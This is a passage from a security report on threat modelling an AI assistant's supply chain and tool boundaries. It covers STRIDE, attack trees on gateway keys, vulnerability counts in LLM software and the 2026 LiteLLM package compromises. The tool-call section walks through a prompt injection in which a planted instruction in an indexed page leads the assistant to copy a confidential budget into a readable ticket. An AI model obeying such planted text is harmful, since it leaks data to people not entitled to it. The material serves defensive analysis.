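All six STRIDE categories apply at this boundary. An attacker who steals the pipeline's token can pose as the pipeline (spoofing) and publish an altered gateway image (tampering). If several jobs share the token, the logs won't show who used it (repudiation). A hostile job can print secrets into its own log (information disclosure), and a flood of jobs can occupy all the build machines (denial of service). If test jobs also have permission to deploy, anyone who can edit a test can change the production system (elevation of privilege).

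Dhandapani analysed a pipeline of common tools such as GitHub and Jenkins in this way, recording the assets, adversaries, STRIDE categories and controls for each threat. The results are a reason not to rely on signatures and provenance alone. Of the 15 threats in the detailed tables, nine have no matching control in SLSA, the build specification that many firms follow. These nine include stolen developer passwords, secrets that a build job prints, and malicious packages from public registries. SLSA does not address denial of service at any of its levels.

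The exact counts should be read with some caution. Dhandapani used the four levels of an early version of SLSA, and two of the nine threats are nearly the same, since both concern missing logs. The summary also says that SLSA's upper levels cover information disclosure, but notes that they contain no controls for secrets in logs. Dhandapani based the analysis on comparing documents and did not test it on a working pipeline.

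Dhandapani assigns each threat to the stage where a control can best stop it. For example, malicious source code that takes effect after the build goes under "build" if a check there would catch it. This makes it easy to divide up the work, but it doesn't show where the threat entered, which the table above records separately.

For the engineering firm, the most useful controls are credentials that expire after one job, a fresh machine for each build, and a second person who approves releases to production. These leave a smaller but serious risk. An attacker who is already inside the pipeline when a real release begins can alter the image and still get a valid signature and a real approval for it. The approver has looked at the request, and probably at the source code, but not at the finished image.

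### Boundary 11: tool calls

Nagaraja and Bahsi describe a threat in three parts: what must be true beforehand, what the attacker does, and what happens as a result. This works well for the ticketing tool because the attack begins at one boundary and does harm at another.

The attacker, an employee, must already be able to edit an indexed document and read a ticket queue that the tool can write to. The employee adds text to a shared project page, telling the assistant to copy other passages into a ticket. Weeks later, a manager asks the assistant about the project. The index returns the page along with a confidential budget that the manager is allowed to read. If the model follows the planted instruction, it opens a ticket containing the budget, and the employee reads it.

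The employee was allowed to edit the page, the manager was allowed to see the budget, and the tool was allowed to open tickets, so checking only whether each action is permitted will miss the attack. The firm can restrict the tool to one queue that few people can read, run it with the manager's own rights, and show the manager the full ticket before sending it. Even then, the manager will sometimes click "confirm" without reading, particularly if the assistant requests confirmation twenty times a day.

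Breaking the threat down this way also shows where one control can prevent several attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that planted instructions and false information in a knowledge base both require the system to accept outside text without checking it. In this example, tighter control over who may edit indexed documents would reduce both.

The firm may need to split the single row if it connects the tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies STRIDE to five parts of the connection: the host application with its client, the model, the tool's server, outside data stores and the authorisation server. For a small internal ticketing tool, one row is probably enough until someone outside the firm runs one of those parts.

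### An attack tree for the gateway's keys

The table treats boundaries one at a time, but an attacker with a specific goal will use whichever boundary is easiest to cross. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works down to the steps that could achieve it. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) introduced the method to a wide audience with the example of opening a safe. The attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR node, but must complete all of the branches under an AND node.

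```
Steal the gateway's provider keys (OR)                 0.078
|
+-- A. A malicious package runs inside the
|      gateway and reads the keys                      0.02
|
+-- B. Decrypt a stolen database (AND)                 0.01
|      +-- copy the gateway's database                 0.10
|      +-- obtain the encryption key                   0.10
|
+-- C. Take over the gateway as administrator (AND)    0.05
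       +-- reach the administration page               0.50
       +-- obtain the administrator's master key       0.10
```

The numbers are yearly probabilities. Route C assumes an administrator can access the provider keys, and the firm would need to check whether this is true for its own version and settings. Route B exists because the gateway keeps credentials in a database. According to its *Security Encryption FAQ*, LiteLLM encrypts provider keys there but leaves some other data unencrypted.

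At an AND node, the probabilities multiply if the steps are independent, so route B has a chance of 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. For an OR node, *Dynamic Vulnerability Criticality Calculator for Industrial Control Systems* (2024) gives the usual formula, which first works out the chance that every route fails:

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.05) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.078

The firm therefore has about a 7.8% chance of losing the keys in a year. Halving the chance of route C, perhaps by letting fewer computers reach the administration page, lowers this to about 5.4%, while removing route B completely lowers it only to about 6.9%. A team that enjoys cryptography might still start with the database. Schneier similarly found that users of the e-mail encryption program PGP worried about the length of their keys when an attacker could much more easily record what they typed.

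Nagaraja and Bahsi use a simpler rule, scoring each risk by its most likely route alone. That would give 5% here, and closing routes A and B would leave that score unchanged. The rule does little harm when one route is far more likely than the others, but it is misleading when there are many unlikely routes.

Small chances add up in Route A. Suppose the gateway's image contains 200 packages, and each has one chance in 10,000 of turning malicious in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. *Forecasting the risk of software choices* (2024) applies the same idea to vulnerabilities. It models a package and its dependencies as an attack tree and calculates the likelihood of exploitation within a set period.

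Assigning the numbers is much harder than combining them. *strideSEA* (2025), a method that combines STRIDE with attack trees, sets low, moderate and high likelihood at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The steps under routes B and C above happen to fit that scale, but route A does not, because the scale has nothing below 10%. Its figures also measure the chance that an attack would succeed if tried, rather than the chance that somebody tries it and succeeds this year. A firm without good data should try several values and see whether its priorities change. In this example, route C remains the largest unless its estimate is more than twice the true value.

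### When one credential serves two purposes

The calculation assumed that stealing the master key and stealing the database's encryption key were independent events, but in some LiteLLM installations the two keys are the same. LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key* explains that the program encrypts stored credentials with a separate "salt key" if the operator has set one, and otherwise with the master key, which is also the administrator's password.

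When two routes share a step, we can consider separately the cases where the attacker completes it and where they don't. Here, the attacker has a 10% chance of stealing the master key. With the key, they need only copy the database or reach the administration page, and the chance of managing at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Without the key, both routes fail. The chance that at least one of these routes succeeds is therefore 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.055, or 5.5%, and adding route A brings the total to about 7.4%.

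This is slightly less than 7.8% because sharing the key makes routes B and C succeed in the same years more often, and a year in which both succeed counts as only one theft of the keys. As long as the three routes keep their individual probabilities, the total must lie between 5% and 8%, however closely the routes are connected.

The small advantage of sharing one key is easily lost, because a key with two uses is usually kept in more places and more people handle it. If the chance of its theft rises from 10% to 11%, the advantage is gone, and at 15% the total is about 10.1%. Recovery is also harder. With separate keys, the firm can respond to a leaked master key by changing the administrator's login. With a shared key, it must also re-encrypt the stored credentials, and LiteLLM warns that a mistake in changing the key can make them unreadable.

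Sharing does much more damage beneath an AND node. Suppose the firm has set a salt key, but one cloud account can both copy the database and read the key. LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* recommends keeping the provider credentials, the master key and the salt key in a secret store. This is sensible, but it makes access to that store extremely valuable. If thieves have a 10% yearly chance of getting the account, the chance of route B succeeding rises from 1% to 10%, because one theft now completes both steps. With the other routes unchanged, the total rises to about 16.2%.

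Redundant machinery has the same problem. The NASA report *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* observes that adding backups cannot reduce the chance of failure below the chance that a single cause disables them all. Similarly, a second access check on the database adds almost no protection if the same account can pass both.

A tree with shared steps is not strictly a tree, because one node has two parents. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) explains that the usual bottom-up calculation can then give wrong probabilities. It instead converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, which splits the calculation into cases much as above. The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of steps but is often compact in practice. The bottom-up method remains correct for labels such as "possible"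 and "impossible", because counting the same step twice doesn't change the result. A small team can therefore use Schneier's yes-or-no version safely even if it has not found every shared credential.

### What each method leaves out

STRIDE broadened the example. Applying its six categories at 13 boundaries gives 78 combinations, and working through them turns up repudiation at the training job and denial of service at the user request, neither of which belongs in an attack tree about stolen keys. However, *TRACE* (2026), a survey of threat-modelling methods that also proposes a new one, lists several familiar weaknesses of STRIDE: large diagrams produce too many threats, poor diagrams produce poor results, and the method doesn't rank threats. Its companion scoring scheme, DREAD, fell out of use because the scores were too subjective. The STRIDE categories also leave out who the attacker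 is and whether an action was authorised. The second omission matters most for the ticketing tool, where every step of the attack was authorised. A team using STRIDE alone could also easily miss the shared master key, because it would examine the database and the administration page separately.

Asset-centred modelling starts from what the firm most wants to protect. The best-developed example for AI is ThreatFinderAI, a free web tool presented in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024). The user chooses a key asset and a property such as confidentiality, then draws the system with a library of 72 symbols. The tool looks up matching threats in published catalogues, including OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS. The user decides which threats apply, chooses controls and can estimate the losses that remain.

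In a test on a healthcare platform, four experts identified 44 threats by hand. Seven people without security training then used the tool on the same design, and four, including a pharmacist, found all the relevant threats. This result is encouraging for a firm with no security specialist. But the experts had also worked from industry reports and academic papers, so the test could not reveal threats that the published literature had missed.

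The tool's filters save time but can remove too much. In a second trial, a law firm planned to use a language model to draft letters and chose the confidentiality of customer data as its goal. The tool identified ten assets and narrowed them to four. It suggested six threats to the customer data, and three remained after the architect excluded those that arise during development. This was reasonable for the law firm, which did not train on its customers' data. The engineering firm does train on its documents, so the same filter would leave out boundaries 3 and 4. Choosing confidentiality as the only goal would also draw attention away from the threat of a tampered model that gives wrong advice.

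ThreatFinderAI is even weaker on the boundaries most specific to this example. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared it with two other methods and found that none of the three had explicit entries for third-party machine-learning libraries or container images. None identified excessive agency either, meaning that a model has more power to act than it should. The firm would probably have to find boundaries 1, 6 and 11 by itself. Seven members of the development team in that study still rated ThreatFinderAI highest on all seven measures, including effort, but they judged it from a written report and had not used it.

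ThreatFinderAI can also turn experts' guesses about frequency and cost into a range of losses by simulating 100,000 outcomes. For the law firm, the experts estimated that it would lose customers up to five times in ten years, at a cost of no more than 500,000 Swiss francs each time. That makes at most 2.5 million francs, but the tool's "pessimistic" result, which one in five simulations should exceed, was about 2.7 million. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the estimates correct. The figures may help a board discuss the risk, but the board should not base a budget on them.

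Attack trees are most useful for connecting distant parts of the system. A malicious package at boundary 1 and stolen keys at boundary 12 appear on the same branch, and the team can compare the benefits of different controls before paying for them. But a tree covers only one goal, and only the attacks somebody thought of. The tree above contains nothing about wrong answers or leaked budgets. Schneier advises giving a finished tree to another person to extend, and repeating this over months if necessary.

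Because of these limits, many analysts combine the methods. The textbook chapter *Attack Trees* (2014) recommends trees both for finding threats and for organising those found in other ways. Nagaraja and Bahsi begin with STRIDE, then build trees for three goals: interfering with treatment, leaking patient records and disrupting the service. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) continues the work on a healthcare assistant with attack–defence trees, which include the defender's measures alongside the attacker's steps. For the engineering firm, a STRIDE table and two or three trees for the worst outcomes would be a sensible amount of work. A catalogue such as ThreatFinderAI's is most useful as a check after the team has made its own list.

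### When to redo the model

Some changes only require updating the estimates in the attack tree. If a researcher publishes a flaw in the gateway's administration page, the firm can raise its estimate for route C and recalculate the total, then lower the estimate after installing the fix. Schneier counts this among the main advantages of keeping a tree.

Other changes alter the diagram itself. If the assistant becomes popular and the firm spreads the model over two servers, traffic that used to stay inside one machine will cross a network. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that communication between machines is insecure by default and needs an isolated network. The table has no row for this traffic, so anyone who only updates the existing rows will overlook it.

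If the firm adds a second tool, it needs to analyse the first one again. Batzolis and colleagues warn that an attacker can chain individually permitted tool calls to produce a result that nobody authorised. With an e-mail tool, for example, a confidential ticket that only employees could read might end up outside the company.

Training on user feedback would make boundary 9 a point of entry to the build as well. Nagaraja and Bahsi's earlier threat model covered a system that only answered requests, and they widened it in a similar way because hospitals also fine-tune their models.

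Replacing the base model means repeating the work at boundaries 2, 4, 5 and 8. Opening the assistant to customers changes the adversary at boundary 9 from an employee with a contract to anyone on the internet. The firm should also review the threat model at least once a year, even if nobody has proposed a change, because permissions accumulate and credentials are reused for other purposes without anyone updating the diagram.

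## What vulnerability records and dependency counts show

The threat model for the engineering firm's assistant had a single row for package installation, although one install command can bring in hundreds of packages written by strangers. Researchers have counted these dependencies to measure how much outside code a team trusts, and they have counted the security flaws people have reported in them, but neither count measures attacks.

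### Code that nobody chose

Cesarano and Monperrus picked their 48 projects by listing the jobs an AI system needs done, such as scheduling training runs or storing search indexes, and asking a language model to suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, documented its use in production.

The projects' own dependency files declare only 4,664 of the 11,508 packages. The rest are transitive dependencies, included because other packages need them. Of the roughly 392 million lines of code, 82.6 million are in the projects themselves and 309 million, nearly four times as many, are in the packages.

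The true total could be higher, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow the dependencies of C and C++ components beyond the first step. Package managers also don't list everything that software needs while running, such as graphics drivers. But few companies would run all 48 projects, and much of the code that a package manager installs never executes. The figures are therefore a better guide to the proportion of unchosen code than to the size of any one system.

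### A few hubs

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Large Language Model Supply Chain*, studied how software packages related to language models depend on one another. They searched the Python Package Index and npm, the main JavaScript registry, for words such as "LLM" and "chatbot", and narrowed 44,303 results to 15,725 relevant packages. They then linked each package to the others in this set that it depended on.

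Nearly two thirds of the packages had no links, but 1,891 packages depended directly on `openai`, a library for calling OpenAI's models. `pandas`, which handles tables of data, had 1,864 dependents, and `transformers`, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, had 1,043.

Hu and colleagues added 180 known flaws to the graph and counted how many packages each could reach. Step 1 in the table means packages that depend directly on the flawed one, step 2 means packages that depend on those, and so on.

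| Step | Average packages reached | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

The abstract presents the averages as the spread of critical flaws, but the results section describes them as covering known flaws in general. The averages are also far from typical. At step 2, the median flaw reaches five packages, but a few flaws in hubs pull the average up to 142.

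One of these was CVE-2023-6730 (a CVE number is the public identifier of a recorded flaw), which affected older versions of `transformers`. It reached 16 packages directly and 1,336 in all. However, the flaw was in a function that loads a document retriever, so a program that never calls this function is not exposed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed package need not affect the software that depends on it, so these figures are upper limits. The dependency graph is a better guide to the reach of a malicious package, because its code may run during installation without anybody calling it.

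### Fixed versions and old flaws

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, studied the code that developers published with 52 open language models. For 33 of the models, the code included a file specifying which package versions to install. 25 of those 33 files allowed at least one version with a known flaw.

Some of these files give an exact version and others a range, such as "4.0 or later". Liu and colleagues found known flaws in 19.8% of the exact versions and 28.5% of the ranges. The figure for ranges probably overstates the danger, because they counted a range as flawed if any version in it was, and an installer normally takes the newest version allowed. When a file gives an exact version, the installer uses that version even if it is flawed. The file for the code-writing model StarCoder, for example, specified `transformers`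 4.28.1, which has a known flaw.

This complicates the worked example's main control at the package boundary, which was to pin every package to a fixed version. Pinning protects the firm from a hostile new release, but it also preserves old flaws until somebody updates the list of versions. Liu and colleagues could identify accepted security-related changes in only nine of the 52 repositories.

A scanner that checks packages against a list of known flaws would also have missed many of these problems for years, because the median flaw became public 56.2 months after the release of the first affected version. The figure was 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

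The total of 890 flaws in this study is weaker evidence about language models than it appears. TensorFlow (an older machine-learning framework), Django (for building websites) and Ansible (for automating server administration) account for 71% of them. The files also matter mainly to people who run the code published with a model, since a firm that only downloads the weights and serves them with vLLM would never install those packages.

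### 529 flaws by component

In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) counted flaws in language-model software in more detail. They selected 567 popular repositories and collected records from public databases, four security companies and huntr, a site that pays people to report flaws in AI software. After removing old, irrelevant and duplicate records, they had 597 left.

Two researchers independently labelled a tenth of these records. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.65. After they clarified the rules, it rose to 0.91 on another tenth. They then labelled the rest, and a third researcher settled disagreements. They dropped 68 records that were irrelevant or too vague. The remaining 529 flaws were reported between January 2023 and October 2024 and affect 75 projects.

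The application layer had 50.3% of the flaws, the model layer 42.7% and the data layer 7.0%. The table breaks the flaws down by component type. Its last column gives each type's share of the 15,725 packages that Hu and colleagues sorted into nearly the same categories.

| Component type | Layer | Flaws | Share of flaws | Share of packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and front ends | Application | 210 | 39.7% | 6.2% |
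| Logging and operations tools | Model | 124 | 23.4% | 3.3% |
| Training frameworks | Model | 67 | 12.7% | 6.6% |
| Orchestration frameworks | Application | 33 | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Model serving (21) and inference (7) | Model | 28 | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Data indexing | Data | 21 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Gateways | Application | 10 | 1.9% | 7.2% |
| Retrieval frameworks | Application | 9 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Vector databases | Data | 8 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
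| Data pipelines | Data | 8 | 1.5% | 11.4% |
| Quantisation | Model | 7 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Plugins and external tools | Application | 4 | 0.8% | 44.3% |

Of these layers, training frameworks, quantisation and data pipelines belong to the build and have 82 flaws, or 15.5% of the total. Logging and operations tools have 23.4% and serve both build and inference, since some record training runs and others monitor the finished service. The remaining 61% are in software that mostly runs at inference. This grouping sorts flaws by where the software runs, which may differ from where an attacker gets in.

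Four projects also account for a third of the 529 flaws. AnythingLLM, a chat application, has 49, and MLflow and Lunary, which help teams track and monitor models, have 44 each. PaddlePaddle, a deep-learning framework, has 41 and probably accounts for most of the flaws in the training row. A firm that uses none of these projects can learn little about its own risk from the percentages.

### What causes the flaws

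Wang and colleagues attribute 242 flaws (45.7%) to poor control of a resource such as a file, a network connection or memory. The largest subgroup, with 130 cases, is path traversal, in which a program accepts a file name from outside that leads it out of the folder it should stay in. For example, the model server TorchServe unpacked uploaded archives without checking the file names inside, so an attacker could write files elsewhere on the machine.

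Another 45 flaws in this group let an outsider choose what the program fetches. By default, TorchServe would download a model from any web address a caller supplied. A further 27 flaws come from unsafe loading of stored objects. In PyTorch's system for distributed training, machines sent each other Python objects in the pickle format, and a hostile object could run code on the coordinating machine. An attacker could therefore attack the build stage without a malicious model file.

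Improper neutralisation accounts for 133 flaws, or 25.1%. In these flaws, a program passes text to another program, which treats part of it as a command. For example, one component of LangChain, a framework for building applications around language models, ran database queries written by the model without checking them, so a user could get the model to write a query that read or deleted other people's data. In 28 of the 133 cases, the basic mistake was trusting the model's output.

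Poor access control caused 65 flaws, or 12.3%. In Lunary, for example, people removed from an organisation could still edit its prompts because their old access tokens kept working. Only 14 flaws, or 2.6%, came from errors in calculation or in handling unusual conditions. One PaddlePaddle function did not check for negative numbers in its input and could access memory outside the area set aside for it. The remaining 75 flaws are of rarer types.

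The percentages are slightly uncertain because the detailed figures in the same table don't match its totals. The detailed figures add up to 226 flaws for resource control and 76 for access control. Using these sums instead doesn't change the order of the causes or shift any share by more than about three percentage points.

Most of these mistakes are familiar from ordinary web software, but standard tools can still miss them. Many tools look for flaws by tracing untrusted data from known entry points, such as web forms, to places where it could do damage. Wang and colleagues point out that a downloaded model can also be untrusted data, and that it may come from many places. In one application, the text template supplied with a model could run code when the program filled it in, and a tool that traces data only from web forms would miss this.

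### Patches that failed

A fix was available for 300 of the 529 flaws. Wang and colleagues found that 24 of these fixes, or 8%, did not work properly and led to 34 further flaws.

LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to data, ran Python code written by the model. Its developers tried to make this safe by rejecting code that contained certain patterns, but someone later found harmful code that contained none of them. MLflow had a similar problem with its check on file paths. Attackers could bypass the original check by encoding the path, and the replacement mishandled the decoding, so attackers could again delete files outside the permitted folder.

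The 8% is a minimum, because a bad fix appears in the records only after somebody tests it and reports the problem. Each bad fix reported also adds at least one new flaw to the total. A project that attracts persistent testers can therefore look worse than a similar one that nobody has checked again.

### Newer counts

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. The advisories cover inference engines such as vLLM and Ollama, as well as LangChain and the LiteLLM gateway. The most common weaknesses were code injection (24 cases), unsafe object loading (22) and command injection (22). Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding error specific to language models. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when they collected the data. The share was 43% in Wang's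 study, but the two studies used different sources, so the difference doesn't show that maintainers have improved.

Shifat and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 100 advisories using OWASP's list for language-model applications, allowing more than one category for each. They assigned 44 to the supply chain, 20 to excessive agency and 18 to prompt injection. The supply-chain category includes accidental flaws in third-party software as well as tampering, so 44 is not a count of components that attackers had tampered with. Every open-source package is third-party software to those who install it, so an ordinary bug in one can fall into this category.

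Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, applied a stricter test. They collected 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers checked whether an attack on each would have to pass through a language model. Only 41 did. In 20, a program ran code or expressions that the model had written. In seven, it ran database queries written by the model, and in another seven the model chose or controlled a harmful action. In the remaining seven, the program displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely. Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% are rated critical in the records.

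The 41 model-specific flaws are one in 70 of everything Ma and colleagues collected, but more than a third of the 116 they considered related to language models at all. A vendor could use the same data to argue either that model-specific flaws hardly matter or that they are a large part of the problem.

None of these studies gives a reliable flaw rate for inference engines. Wang and colleagues recorded only seven flaws in inference software and 21 in model serving, but these low counts do not mean the code is unusually sound. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a count of 929 bugs in five inference engines, more than 35% of which caused problems other than crashes, such as wrong output or hanging. Most bugs are not security flaws, but engines with this many bugs probably contain more security flaws than anyone has reported.

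### Where people are paid to look

Wang and colleagues labelled 597 records, 397 of them from huntr. Hu and colleagues took 148 of their 180 flaws from huntr. Ma and colleagues took the flaws from public databases but the list of components from huntr. All three studies partly reflect which projects huntr covers, so they don't confirm one another as strongly as their separate totals suggest.

Wang and colleagues removed duplicates only from the other sources, so public databases may also contain many of the 397 flaws. Such overlap would make the records more trustworthy but wouldn't remove the bias, because a bounty can be why someone looked for the flaw.

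Bounties probably also influence which types of flaw people report. A hunter can install a chat application on a laptop and demonstrate a path traversal in an afternoon, whereas finding a flaw in software that coordinates training across hundreds of graphics processors takes more equipment and patience.

Comparing flaws with package numbers supports this suspicion. Applications and front ends make up 6.2% of packages but have 39.7% of the flaws, whereas plugins and external tools make up 44.3% of packages and have 0.8%. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues covered only popular repositories, while Hu and colleagues included many packages that hardly anyone uses. Front ends also deserve attention because they take input directly from users. Even so, plugins are unlikely to be hundreds of times safer. More plausibly, few people have examined them, so a clean record for an obscure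 tool is weak evidence that it is safe to connect to a model.

### From flaws to attacks

The number of recorded flaws has risen much faster than the amount of software could have. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for the year by 13 November 2026, and that another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The counts for AI software up to 2024 predate this surge, so a higher total today would not show that the software had become less secure.

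VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to published flaws has stayed at about 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has grown with the number published. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar figure for flaws discovered by AI.

Neither percentage shows how many of Wang's 529 flaws attackers have used. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, deliberately omits the ratio of exploited to published flaws. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the published total can grow even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

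The number of flaws known to be exploited also depends on where people look for attacks. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began using five of the program's flaws within a day of the flaws receiving CVE numbers, and eventually used eight. None of the eight appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, so anyone relying on that catalogue alone would have concluded that attackers were ignoring the program. Attacks on a little-used AI component could easily be missed in the same way if nobody runs a decoy for it.

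Vulnerability records are most useful when a team looks up the exact versions in its own system. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends prioritising vulnerabilities by evidence of exploitation, exposure and effect on the business, because severity scores alone are not enough. For the engineering firm, a moderate flaw in the gateway's administration page, which every office computer can reach, would normally take priority over a critical one in a conversion tool that runs twice a year on an isolated machine.

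## Case reports of compromised packages and release pipelines

Attackers compromised LiteLLM, the gateway in the worked example, twice in 2026. Neither attack exploited a coding flaw in LiteLLM itself, so a count of its recorded vulnerabilities would not have predicted either. The detailed accounts its maintainers published let us follow each attack from the first stolen credential to the machines where the malicious code ran.

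### March: a poisoned security scanner

The first compromise began in a different project, Trivy, an open-source scanner that developers run in their release pipelines to find known flaws in their software. Trivy's pipeline on GitHub included an automated job that ran code from pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose to a project. The security company JFrog explains in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* that this type of job runs with the repository's privileges and can read its secrets, so a malicious pull request could steal them. JFrog had recently found the same weakness in other open-source projects.

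On 19 March a hacking group known as TeamPCP used a Trivy service account to publish a poisoned version of the scanner. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub's pipelines. A tag is a label that anyone with enough access to the repository can move to different code, so a project that specified an older version by its tag could receive the poisoned one.

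LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner without pinning it to a specific version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names two further weaknesses that turned this into a compromise of LiteLLM. All pipeline steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing packages and container images. Trivy could therefore read these credentials, although it did not need them.

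At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code looked for SSH keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials, database passwords, tokens for the container manager Kubernetes, and environment variables, which often contain passwords. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

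The LiteLLM maintainers' initial evidence was that the attackers "bypassed official CI/CD workflows" and uploaded the malicious March versions straight to PyPI. Akamai (2026) also describes a direct upload. The pipeline leaked the credentials but did not build the malicious packages. Some papers say that these versions came out of LiteLLM's legitimate pipeline, possibly because the maintainers' update also mentions unauthorised access to the "publishing pipeline". If LiteLLM had been publishing signed provenance at the time, the March versions would have lacked it, and a user who checked could have noticed.

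LiteLLM's official container image did not contain the malicious packages, because its build uses fixed dependency versions and does not install LiteLLM from PyPI. Teams that built their own containers during those hours and installed the newest LiteLLM were exposed. So were teams whose agent framework installed it as a transitive dependency.

### Code that runs without an import

Installing a Python package normally copies its files into a folder called site-packages, where they do nothing until a program imports them. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the malicious code in LiteLLM version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported the gateway module, so a machine that installed this version but never started the gateway was probably unharmed.

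Version 1.82.8 removed that condition by adding a startup file. Each time Python starts, it looks in site-packages for files ending in ".pth". These files are meant to list extra folders for Python to search for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with an import command. An attacker who adds such a file can therefore run code whenever any Python program starts on that installation, including programs that don't use LiteLLM.

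This trick also led to the attack's discovery. According to Snyk, a security company, in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malicious code started a second Python process, which read the startup file and started a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. The attackers had not intended this crash. A user named McMahon traced it to the newly installed package and published his findings, which spread to several programming forums within the hour.

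The October release also used a startup file, and added a second method. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes a module with a name that Python imports automatically at startup, a feature meant for an administrator's local settings. The module launched a background process that every hour looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, ran the credential stealer again, and downloaded and ran code from that server. An owner who changed all the passwords before removing the process could have the new ones stolen within an hour.

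A startup file, like code in a model folder, can affect different stages depending on which machine runs it. On a build machine, it can steal release credentials. If the same installation then goes into a production container, the file runs again there, alongside the live system's keys and data.

### How long the March versions were available

The maintainers say the two March versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and says the first user report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes. These accounts are incompatible, and the download figures fit PyPI's better.

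PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM usually has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute by PyPI's estimate. At that rate, all versions together would have 68,000 installs in 40 minutes, far fewer than the downloads of the malicious versions alone. In 152 minutes they would have about 258,000, of which 119,000 is 46%, which fits PyPI's conclusion that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the newest version.

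The difference matters because a company that searched its logs for only the first 40 minutes could have missed an infection. LiteLLM's advice was more cautious than its estimate. It told users to check for installations between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. By then, the maintainers and PyPI had deleted the packages.

The number of victims is much less certain. One busy release pipeline can download a package hundreds of times a day, while a single download to a company's internal mirror can supply every machine there. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of release pipelines. The pipeline figure is higher than PyPI's download count, so it must include pipelines that did not download a malicious version directly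 from PyPI. Thieves also may not have used every exposed credential.

### October: one key that nobody revoked

After March the maintainers set out to rebuild their release process. They planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, and to replace the long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones. They also formed a working group to build threat models. The October attacker got in through an experimental tool that was largely unrelated to publishing packages.

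*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's root-cause report, traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's installation of its Agent Platform, which ran AI agents that wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub. The team soon noticed the mistake, overwrote the file's history and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, and it still worked more than four months later.

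On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed only enough access to propose changes, but their token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had all the owner's permissions. GitHub treats this kind of token as if its holder had already passed two-factor authentication, so it did not ask for a second factor before sensitive actions.

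The attacker then added code to temporary branches of internal repositories, which started pipeline jobs that sent out the secrets they could access. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker deleted the records of these jobs a few minutes later. The stolen secrets included the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, which let the attacker propose a change as one engineer and approve it as the other.

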